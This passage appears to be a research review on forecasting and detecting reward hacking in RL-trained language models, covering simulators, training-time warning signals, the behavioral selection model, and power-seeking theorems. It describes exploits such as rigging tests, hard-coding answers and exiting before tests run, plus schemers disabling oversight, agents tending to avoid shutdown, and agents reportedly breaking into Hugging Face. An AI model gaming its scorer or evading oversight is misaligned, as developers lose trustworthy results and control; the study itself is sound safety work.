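The test also put the real runs at a disadvantage as predictors. Deng and colleagues split the ten real runs of each recipe into two halves, used one half to predict the other, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. When one half has a later average onset than the full set, the other must have an earlier one. Suppose the ten runs have a mean onset of step 100 and the five held-out runs have a mean of 90. The other five must then have a mean of 110, so a prediction based on them is off by 20 steps, while a forecast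 of 100 is off by 10.

A forecast equal to the mean of all ten runs always has half the error of the five-run forecast, and the ratio should be similar for medians. Halving the five-run forecast's 26.9% error gives about 13.4%, and SimHack's error was 12.9%. SimHack therefore did about as well as a forecaster who already knew the results of all ten runs. This is impressive for a simulator fitted to a model about one seventh the size, although some of it may be luck, since only seven recipes were informative.

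The 26.9% figure also overstates the error of five real runs, because it includes the noise in the held-out half. If two separate sets of five runs have independent, roughly normal errors, each set would miss the true median by about 26.9%/√2, or 19%.

A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes hold needs to know how early onset could come more than the median onset. Deng and colleagues therefore compared forecasts of the step by which 20% of runs had reached onset. In their measure, a forecast that is too late counts four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% for forecasts from five real runs. A loss of 7.9% could mean that forecasts were about 10% too late or about 39% too early. With 32 rollouts per prompt, SimHack's loss was 14.4%, compared with 3.8% for the real runs.

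SimHack takes less processor time than real runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours. A single run of the larger model took about 49 hours, so running each of the eight recipes five times would take nearly 2,000. SimHack also requires the larger model's starting probabilities. To estimate them, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 prompts, about 20 times as many as in an average training run of that model. If sampling accounts for half the processor time of a training run, this would add about 500 hours. The same measurements can be used for every recipe that starts from the same policy, so the saving grows with the number of recipes.

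### Why the initial hacking rate doesn't settle the onset

In Prime Intellect's planted-word runs, rarer words generally took longer to spread. But in the coding runs, Deng and colleagues found cases where the policy that hacked more before training reached onset later. SimHack's structure suggests several reasons why the average hacking rate before training can be a poor predictor of when onset occurs.

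Training reinforces a hack only if other rollouts in its group score lower. A policy that hacks in 1% of rollouts, but only on prompts it otherwise always solves, may therefore learn to hack more slowly than one that hacks in 0.1% of rollouts on prompts it usually fails.

The order of the prompts also affects when hacking begins. Developers often put easy problems first, but in these experiments hacking began earlier with that order than with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard prompts come late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with a hack. This is consistent with the finding of Wong and colleagues that an easier set of problems reduces hacking, since moving hard problems to the end only concentrates the opportunities for a hack to gain an advantage, which replacing those problems would remove.

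Deng and colleagues used SimHack to look for a better order. They simulated a collection of candidates, picked four promising hand-designed ones, and trained real models with them. Onset, the point at which half of the rollouts were hacks, came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Before onset, the new orders also raised the rate of correct solutions without hacking by a relative 4.7%. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

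The standard orders included one that put the most hack-prone prompts first, so the delay compared with only a random order may be smaller than 96.6%. The new orders also postpone hacking without removing the loophole, so a developer benefits only if training finishes before hacking appears or stops when it does.

Deng and colleagues also used the fitted additive term to estimate how strongly a rewarded hack on each prompt raised hacking elsewhere, and ranked the prompts by this estimate. The task in the top-ranked prompt is to count the ways to colour a grid under certain rules. The example rollout hard-codes the right answers for three grid sizes, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and returns 0 for every other size. A forecaster who looked only at the most common failures could have overlooked this simple hack. Developers can use the ranking to choose prompts to inspect, but they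 would need to compare training runs with and without those prompts to confirm that they cause the spread.

### What the simulator has to know in advance

SimHack can forecast only behaviours that someone has already put into a category. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes because they had designed the environments around them, and had a program that could label every rollout. If the policy found a different exploit, the program would probably label it "other", and SimHack would treat it as having no effect on later behaviour. The method allows more categories, but each one needs a detector and enough examples in the reference runs.

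The reference runs also have to contain the hack. If the small model never discovers it, there is no data on how it spreads. Each sender and receiver vector belongs to a particular prompt, so SimHack can reorder the prompts from the reference runs or leave some out. It has no vectors for prompts outside those runs, so a developer who adds new tasks to the training set would need new reference runs or some way to infer the missing vectors.

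Very rare hacks create another problem. If a hack never appears in the samples for a prompt, its estimated probability is zero and its logit is undefined, so SimHack replaces the zero with a small positive number. Lowering this number from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million subtracts 4.6 from the starting logit, and no data determine which value is right. This could affect many prompts, since a hack that occurs in 0.09% of rollouts on every prompt would be missing from all 1,024 samples on about 40% of prompts.

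All the training tasks were short. The model wrote a single answer of at most 1,536 tokens, without reasoning first or using tools. SimHack's three categories can't record gradual progress towards a long hack, because an agent that completes 18 of 20 steps counts as "other", just like one that fails at the first step. A version for long episodes would probably need categories for partial progress.

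The results also come from a single model family. Vectors fitted to a small Qwen model may give poor forecasts for a GPT-OSS model, since hacking spread between coding problems much more easily in EleutherAI's GPT-OSS models than in its Qwen 3 models.

### Phase transitions as models grow

Small models may also fail to show what larger ones will do because the larger ones adopt a different strategy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. In four of those five, they found a *phase transition*, a size at which the agent's behaviour changed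 qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply.

In one example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small models learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger models stop the car on the ramp and never let it join. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if the ramp car waits, and all 21 travel at 23 metres per second if it merges. Waiting gives an average speed of 23.8 metres per second, so it earns a higher reward even though one car never arrives.

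A forecaster who plotted the small models' results would have seen no problem in either reward and had no reason to expect a stopped car. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending visible trends is not enough to catch every reward hack. Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because in most of their environments the two remained positively correlated even when optimising the proxy reduced the true reward.

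An apparent jump can hide a gradual change, though. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose much more smoothly. A graph with one run per size would have shown a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended on the seed.

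The same pattern appeared when they reset the final layers of an existing half-billion-parameter model and retrained it 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs failed to learn the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all learned it. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a forecaster should train several seeds at each size and track how many hack. A few hacking runs at a small size could be an early sign of a change that looks sudden in single runs.

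This approach is limited because the second group of runs can itself appear abruptly as models get larger. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared only once a model had three layers, so even hundreds of runs with a smaller model would not have included one.

SimHack's median onset can jump for the same reason. Suppose a run lasts 400 steps, and 45% of seeds start hacking near step 200 while the rest never do. The median onset is 400, because runs that never hack are assigned an onset of 400. If the share that hack rises to 55%, the median drops to near 200. A forecast should therefore also give the share of simulated runs that reach onset, which changes only from 45% to 55% in this example.

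A forecaster can't assume that a larger or more capable model will hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on long programming tasks, with some tests that the agents could optimise against and others that were held back. Nearly all the models did well on the available tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the two sets of tests. However, these were finished models that differed in more than size, and a large gap may reflect poor general design as well as deliberate shortcuts.

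SimHack's success in moving from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters bears on a narrower question than the one Pan and colleagues raise. SimHack starts from rollouts of the larger model, so it doesn't have to predict that model's initial behaviour from the small one. It can therefore account for a listed hack that the larger model already uses but the small model rarely tries. The test shows that, for two known hacks in one model family, rewarded behaviour spread similarly enough at both sizes to give useful forecasts.

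The test doesn't include a strategy that only the larger model can carry out. In the traffic example, SimHack would need a category for stopping the car, and reference runs in which small models stopped and earned reward for it. If those models always merged, the data wouldn't show how stopping spreads. Sampling the larger model before training might not help either, because the agents in the traffic simulation learned their behaviour during training. The step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is also much smaller than the range of sizes that Pan and colleagues covered, so both models could easily be on the same side of a transition.

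## Warning signs during training

A developer who couldn't forecast a strategy before a run may still catch it early once the run has begun. Forecasting is easier during the run because the developer can examine the policy as it changes. But the forecast is less useful, since the run has already used part of its budget and the warning may come only a few dozen steps before the strategy takes over. That may still be enough time to stop the run or repair the scorer.

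The proxy reward gives no warning of a hack, because it keeps rising as the hack spreads. Reward variance within groups is little better, since in Prime Intellect's runs it peaked only as the hack was taking over. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* proposed the trend in importance-sampling estimates as a signal, based only on fine-tuning runs. Two other signals come from reinforcement learning runs: how well the model can explain its scorer's weaknesses, and how similar its rollouts have become.

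### Proxy reward internalization

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, argue that a model trained with a flawed scorer learns how the scorer differs from the real task before it exploits the difference regularly. They divide this knowledge, which they call proxy reward internalization, into three components:

- judging whether a solution does the intended task
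- predicting whether the scorer will accept it
- describing a way to pass the scorer without doing the task.

A model can also use this knowledge honestly, to write solutions that satisfy both the scorer and the task.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems from the CodeContests collection. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. They measured real performance with a complete suite that they never used in training. They counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

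Three exploits worked, the same three as in the replication by Golechha and colleagues, and the prompts mentioned none of them. A solution could return an object that equaled anything it was compared with, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed".

Beigi and colleagues measured the three components in three ways. For stated reasoning, two other language models read each rollout's reasoning and scored each component from 0 to 5. For direct questions, the researchers showed the model a finished solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether it would pass a limited test suite, and how it could pass without solving the task. The same two judges scored the answers. In an audit, the judges agreed with each other on 94% of the labels and with human annotators on 92%.

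The third measurement used the model's internal activations. For each component, the researchers subtracted the average activation on examples with low marks from the average on examples with high marks. This gave them a direction, and they tracked how far the activations pointed along it during training.

About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked directly were missing from its written reasoning. Beigi and colleagues therefore based their main measure, here called the internalization score, on direct questions. This score is the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's answers get at least 4 out of 5 on all three components.

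### The 40-step lead

The components passed a threshold of 0.25 in order, all of them before hacking became common.

| Event | Step, by direct questions | Step, by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness passes 0.25 | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting acceptance passes 0.25 | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning about exploits passes 0.25 | 103 | 96 |

The internalization score reached 0.35 near step 124. About 40 steps later, near step 164, the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

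Beigi and colleagues tested whether the internalization score adds information to a simple count of hacks. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before this onset by current hack rate and internalization score. The table shows the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Internalization score | Hacking under 5% now | Hacking 5–15% now | Hacking 15–30% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
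| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with low scores hacked at about the same rate 20 steps later, while those with high scores hacked far more. On average, a checkpoint that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score went on to hack more than one with a low score that already hacked 15–30% of the time. This is the best evidence for the method. The comparison controls for the current hack rate but not for its recent growth, which any developer with a hack detector could measure. If hacking was already accelerating in most of the high-scoring checkpoints, a graph of the hack rate might have predicted the increase equally well.

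A developer with the complete test suite might not have needed the internalization score. The pass rate on that suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and eventually fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%. The decline began about 24 steps before the internalization score reached 0.35, though it may have been too small to notice at first.

### Changing the scorer and removing the directions

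Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training with different scorers. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the remaining one, which made up 85–91% of hacks in each case. The model became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. This could help a developer who has just patched a loophole predict what the model will try next.

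When they switched to the complete test suite, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the internalization score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed scorer, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They connect this rapid return to the knowledge the model had kept.

The remaining 3% hack rate could also explain much of the speed. In the replicator model, growing from 3% to 25% takes 2.4 units of time, while growing from 1 in 10,000 to 25% takes 8.1. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a model with the same hack rate but a low internalization score.

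The switch to the complete suite also shows that the internalization score can give a false warning. For 80 steps, the score was well above the level that had preceded hacking, yet there was almost no hacking because the scorer no longer rewarded it. The score measures what the model has learned about exploits, so a forecaster also has to know whether the scorer still rewards them. One of the six other models that Beigi and colleagues trained, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained as an assistant, ended with a higher score than the main model (0.82 versus 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% versus 65%).

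To test whether the activation directions affect behaviour, the researchers removed all three from the model's activations as it worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed control directions, and coding accuracy without a scorer fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the model also wrote fewer solutions that both passed the incomplete suite and did part of the real task, and more that failed. The directions therefore seem to help the model satisfy the scorer whether or not it cheats.

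### How firm the lead is

The 40-step lead comes from curves that Beigi and colleagues averaged over runs, but they don't report how many. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, lists the number of independent runs among the facts a defensible report on reward hacking should include. The 200 checkpoints don't make up for the missing number, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. If the 200 came from ten runs, the evidence would be closer to ten observations than to 200.

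Onset can vary a lot between runs. Deng and colleagues found an average error of 23.5% in forecasts from five real runs. For an onset at step 164, that would be 39 steps, almost exactly the claimed lead. The lead may be steadier than the onset if the internalization score also rises late in runs that start hacking late. To show this, the researchers would have to report the lead for each run, including any in which the warning came too late or never came.

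Averaging also hides how fast hacking spreads in a single run. On the averaged curve, the hack rate rose from 25% to about 40% in 16 steps. But the checkpoints with high scores and little hacking went from under 5% to 37% in 20 steps, about twice as fast. Hacking probably rises more suddenly in individual runs than on the averaged curve, and at different times.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive", so they did not fix it in advance and then test it as an alarm level. They report that the internalization score still rises first at nearby thresholds, but the length of the warning depends heavily on the threshold. In their data, sustained hacking followed within about 20 steps of the score reaching 0.55, within about 40 steps of it reaching 0.35, and more than 60 steps after it reached 0.15. An alarm at 0.15 would be of little use because an honest model scores roughly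 the same.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of hacking more carefully. It uses 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance, each with one threshold for the gap between proxy and true reward and one for the shortcut behaviour, and reports the range of starting steps they give. Five of its authors then checked in a blinded audit whether the shortcuts were visible around those steps. Reporting the lead time as a range in this way would show how much of the 40 steps depends on the choice of threshold.

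Nobody could have made the activation measurements at step 22 of a live run, because Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer would need directions from a previous run, and they might not fit a new model or a new exploit. Some evidence suggests they would carry over to new exploits. When the researchers left one type of exploit out of the calculation and tested the directions on it, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

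### Hacks that come before the reasoning

Training can reinforce a hack that the model doesn't recognise as one. A measure of how much the model reasons about the scorer could therefore stay low while the model earns reward from accidental exploits, like those EleutherAI found early in training.

In a training run by Beigi and colleagues, the model submitted the object that equals everything at step 40 and seemed to treat it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. A program that searched the code for this known exploit would have found it at step 40, long before the internalization score reached 0.35.

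The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked the model about a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, it defended 82% of them as correct solutions, but by step 200 only 14%. The component for judging correctness had already passed its threshold at step 27, but the marking scheme rewards a clear, well-argued judgement even when it is wrong. Its early rise therefore doesn't show that the model could already tell hacks from real solutions.

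In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a quite different sequence in two smaller models, with three and four billion parameters. They used medium and hard programming problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution failed. They then did this less often, and from about step 10 to step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that printed a message and checked nothing. Both models followed this sequence with all five seeds.

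In these runs, a developer would have had little warning from counting only successful hacks and much more from counting failed attempts too, but might have relaxed when the attempts declined. Whether the attempts returned depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. With easier problems, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, while the other model solved fewer and started rewriting tests again. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner. Failed attempts combined with a low rate of honest solutions may therefore be a better warning than either alone.

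Wu and Tang also tracked activation directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They calculated these from pairs of everyday sentences and found that the directions hardly changed during training, so a developer could prepare them in advance. The shortcut direction rose along with the hack rate, so it detects hacking well, but it's not clear that it does so early. The direction for awareness of being evaluated followed hacking only weakly. This suggests that a model can learn to hack without first thinking much about its scorer. It doesn't directly contradict Beigi and colleagues, because a model's awareness of being evaluated is different from its ability to predict what a scorer will accept.

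Some activation monitors detect a hack before the model finishes writing it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports such early signals in models fine-tuned to hack. These signals could help a developer block individual responses, but they don't show that hacking will become more common later in training.

### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

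Huang and colleagues developed a warning signal that needs no examples of exploits and no judges. It measures whether the rollouts on a prompt are pushing the model in the same direction. Their coupling kernel measures this too, but it uses gradients with respect to every parameter, which take up too much memory. For the new signal, they use v_i, the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. For G rollouts, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index* is

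MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖² = 1 + 2·Σ_(i<j) v_i·v_j / Σ ‖v_i‖²

If the rollouts are unrelated, the products v_i·v_j are close to zero and the index is close to 1. If all the vectors are identical, the index is G. For 16 vectors of equal length with an average cosine similarity of c, the index is 1 + 15c, or 8.5 when c is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues measured the index on three datasets in two models before reinforcement learning, and set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. With 16 rollouts of equal length, this corresponds to an average similarity of 0.0009. The alarm therefore goes off at the first measurable departure from the starting state, while the rollouts are still almost unrelated.

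Such a sensitive alarm can also go off by chance. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 will exceed the threshold even when nothing has changed. A run of 1,000 steps with one independent reading per step would produce one or two false alarms. Requiring several high readings in a row would remove most of them.

In their GRPO runs, the index crossed the threshold early in training and surged much later, and accuracy then collapsed suddenly. The index also rose before the collapse with several other training methods. They took the threshold from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, rather than fitting it to the collapses it was meant to predict. In this respect, the test is stronger than that of the internalization score. But an early crossing gives little indication of when the collapse will come.

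The index also can't identify the strategy that is taking over. Its formula contains no rewards or labels, so 16 rollouts that solve a problem by the same sound method could have the same index as 16 that rig `run_tests()` in the same way. A developer would still have to read the rollouts to tell which had happened. The index also might not rise when a strategy takes over. Huang and colleagues prove that the parameter gradients converge if the vectors v_i do, but a reliable warning would require the converse, that the v_i converge whenever the parameter gradients do.

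They tested the index on collapses in accuracy, not on reward hacking, which may look different. They argue that a model needs many strategies to stay accurate on questions with many different answers, so concentrating on one eventually ruins its accuracy. GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, was an exception, since a single strategy can produce the right option for many questions. Similarly, a policy could concentrate completely on a hack that works on every prompt and earn more reward than before, with no collapse in the training curve.

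*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simpler signal for agents that work over many turns, which is the number of turns per episode. In its training runs, this number rose sharply about fifteen steps before the reward fell, and the paper suggests an alarm at about 1.5 times the normal number. Like the index, this signal shows that the agent's behaviour is changing but not what the new strategy is. A successful hack may also shorten episodes, since an agent that ends the program before the tests run can finish early, so developers should watch for sudden drops as well as jumps.

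## Predicting strategies from what the reward favours

Some theories, like the Mirrored Entanglement Index, use the reward and the environment to predict what kind of behaviour would do well, and need no list of exploits. Such a theory helps a forecaster only as far as it rules out some strategies. It may predict a specific strategy, a class of strategies, or only a direction in which training tends to push.

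### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, a way to predict what will drive an AI system's behaviour after training. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning anything inside the system that influences its actions, such as a goal, a habit or a rule of thumb. A pattern spreads when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. The model applies the logic of the replicator equation to the causes of behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

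The model is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each outcome to the outcomes it brings about. For the coding puzzles with the `run_tests()` loophole, the main chain would be:

pattern → rigged tests → accepted answer → high reward → stronger pattern → influence in deployment → long-term power

Deployment is the use of the finished system. The forecaster asks which patterns cause the actions that make their own influence in deployment most likely. Three classes of pattern do well by this standard, and they aim at different parts of the chain:

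- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment for its own sake, or at something just before it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at influence in deployment as a means to long-term power, which they can use for almost any goal.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of context-dependent drives. Each drive aims at something earlier in the chain, such as hard-coding test cases or flattering the user.

Fitness-seekers can also have different aims. One might aim for high reinforcement on each individual action, while another might aim to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets.

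### Three motives that earn the same reward

Suppose honest attempts at the puzzles succeed 30% of the time and otherwise compile but fail the tests. Their average reward is 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, while attempts that rig the tests always earn 3.5. A kludge rigs the tests because it habitually defines `run_tests()` whenever the prompt mentions it. A fitness-seeker works out what the checker will accept and supplies it. A schemer does the same because it expects a high score to preserve its goal through to deployment.

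The replicator equation gives the result of a long training run. The starting shares in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Share before training | Average reward | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 99.889% | 1.4 | about 0% |
| Kludge | 0.1% | 3.5 | 90% |
| Fitness-seeker | 0.01% | 3.5 | 9% |
| Schemer | 0.001% | 3.5 | 0.9% |

Selection removes the honest pattern but leaves the relative shares of the other three unchanged, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. If the kludge and the schemer swapped starting shares, the schemer would end with 90%, and every rollout and reward in the run could look the same. The forecast therefore depends on the *prior*, a judgement about how common or how easy to learn each pattern is before selection. The prior matters even more under plain softmax ascent, because the most common of several equally rewarded strategies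 gains share relative to the others.

More varied training tasks could break the tie between the kludge and the fitness-seeker. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have a different loophole, for which the kludge has no habit. The kludge earns 1.4 on those tasks and the fitness-seeker earns 3.5, so the average gap is 0.21. The fitness-seeker then makes up its tenfold disadvantage in ln(10)/0.21, or about 11 units of time. Rigged tests overtake honest attempts in only about 3 units. But training may meanwhile give the kludge a habit for the new loophole. Variety also doesn't separate the fitness-seeker from the schemer, because both work out what each checker accepts.

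Whether a model is a kludge or a fitness-seeker matters for predicting new exploits, even when both earn the same reward. A kludge learns an exploit only after some rollout has found it by chance. A fitness-seeker can look for loopholes in a scorer it has not seen before, so if fitness-seeking spreads during a run, the initial probabilities of unlisted exploits will poorly predict their later ones. Existing experiments don't settle which class current models belong to. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of three exploits, their model switched to the third. Either a general search for loopholes or three separate habits would produce that result.

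### What the selection model leaves out

In the comments on the original proposal, Oliver Habryka objected that it ignores reflection: a system that thinks about its own aims may change them without any reward being involved. One of the proposal's authors later accepted this in a clarification, writing that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The clarification also compares AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as on natural selection. AI systems could develop something similar to culture once they stay coherent over long periods and can share memories, but at present their errors tend to accumulate in very long contexts.

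The clarification also explains that the classes matter, even if they behave alike in training, because they may behave differently in deployment. A schemer might disable oversight or influence how developers train later models, whereas a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented strategy. The claim that the classes behave alike in training assumes that one behaviour earns the most reward. If several tie, different patterns could behave differently during training too.

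The model also passes over the particular paths by which a motive arises, which is a serious gap for anyone forecasting a single run.

People also disagree about how much prior probability to give fitness-seeking. Those who favour a high prior argue that "do whatever scores well" is a simple aim that works on every task, while a kludge needs a separate drive for each kind of task. But the aim is only a small part of what the system has to learn. It must also learn how to write the code, search the files and deceive the checker. If those skills are just as hard to learn with the aim as without it, the aim's simplicity gives fitness-seeking no prior advantage.

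Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Two months later, agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their scorer worked. Their behaviour is consistent with that description, but also with a kludge that had encountered many hidden scorers in training.

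The selection model therefore narrows the forecast to a few classes of motive. It rules out patterns that consistently get less reward than an available alternative, so it counts against honest attempts in the example. A forecaster still has to know what the checker accepts to identify the specific exploit.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A forecaster could rule out reward hacking if no policy change could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such unhackable proxies exist.

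They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. The owner values the kitchen no more than the attic or the bedroom, so skipping it can at most cancel out the gain from cleaning one more rewarded room.

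This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy reward is 0.5 and the true reward is 1.5. If it switches to never cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 60% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 but the true reward falls to 0.6.

The same thing happens in nearly every environment, because expected reward is linear. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later times counting for less if the designers discount them. The policy's expected reward is

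J = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

Each reward function R is thus a fixed direction in the space of possible counts F. For the robot, the proxy reward points along (1, 1, 0) and the true reward along (1, 1, 1). Changing the counts by (0.1, 0, −1) raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9. Whenever two rewards point in different directions and the policy can change the counts in any direction, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

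Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same. The result still holds for only the policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only those that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets has some volume in the space of policies. But for a finite set of policies that differ in their state-action visit counts, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The proofs cover finite environments in which reward depends only on the current state and action.

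A language model samples its tokens, so its policy is stochastic. The policies its parameters can produce have zero volume in the space of all possible policies over long texts, but the geometry is much the same. The proxy and the true reward each have a gradient with respect to the parameters. Unless one gradient is zero or both point in exactly the same direction, some small parameter change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

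Training may never make that change. Gradient ascent on the robot's proxy would push it towards cleaning the attic and the bedroom more often, which also raises the true reward. A small first step of gradient ascent can do harm only if the gradients of the proxy and the true reward are more than 90 degrees apart, whereas hackability requires only that they differ. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as just as troubling as the reverse, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They suggest weighting each pair of policies by the chance that training encounters it, but that chance is what a forecaster is trying to estimate.

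The theorem means that a developer can't argue that a test suite is safe just because it captures part of the task and nothing contrary to it. It doesn't show which scorers a model will actually hack, because nearly every scorer is hackable in this sense, including those that a model will never hack.

### Counting the rewards that favour keeping options open

The power-seeking theorems are about what most reward functions have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the first of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). It applies to Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

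In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die immediately, or go right and end with either a cherry or an apple. There are six possible ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
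| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying alive is best in four of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, because it leads to two of them and death leads to one. If a living player could reach a thousand outcomes, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 rankings.

The general theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled, then at least as many relabellings of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it when they could end up elsewhere.

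Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure a state's power by the best average reward an agent could get from that state, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay in the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can stay in the best of nine gets 9/10.

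These results count every relabelling equally, so they don't show how likely a particular reward function is. Designers choose rewards for a purpose, as the paper acknowledges, and the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Under most relabellings, an agent should avoid staying in one spot for ever, but with average speed as the proxy reward, the car did best by stopping on the ramp and staying there. That proxy was one of the exceptions, and the theorem gives no way to recognise an exception without examining the reward itself.

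Counting the real training tasks that a strategy helps with might be more useful than counting the imaginary rewards that favour it. If network access helps with 600 of a run's 1,000 tasks, training can reinforce getting access on those 600. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion is similar, in that persistence and collaboration were useful in many legitimate tasks before agents used them for an attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a count predicts which strategies training will produce.

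### From optimal agents to trainable ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so theorems about optimal policies may not describe them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if the same swap of its parameters (for example, the rewards attached to outcomes) turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In each family of settings related by relabelling, at least as many then favour B as favour A. If there are n such swaps, and they always produce different settings, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

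The condition covers an agent that picks the best outcome and one that learns rewards by trial and error. It even covers one that picks outcomes at random, provided B is larger than A. It excludes a procedure that always does the same thing, whatever the reward.

The theorem's predictions can reverse depending on whether the agent chooses between actions or between eventual outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the agent chooses by the rewards attached to the actions themselves, most reward settings lead to death, because four of the five actions do. If it chooses by where it will eventually end up, most settings lead it down the ladder. A forecaster has to know which description fits a training run before using the theorem to predict even the direction of the tendency.

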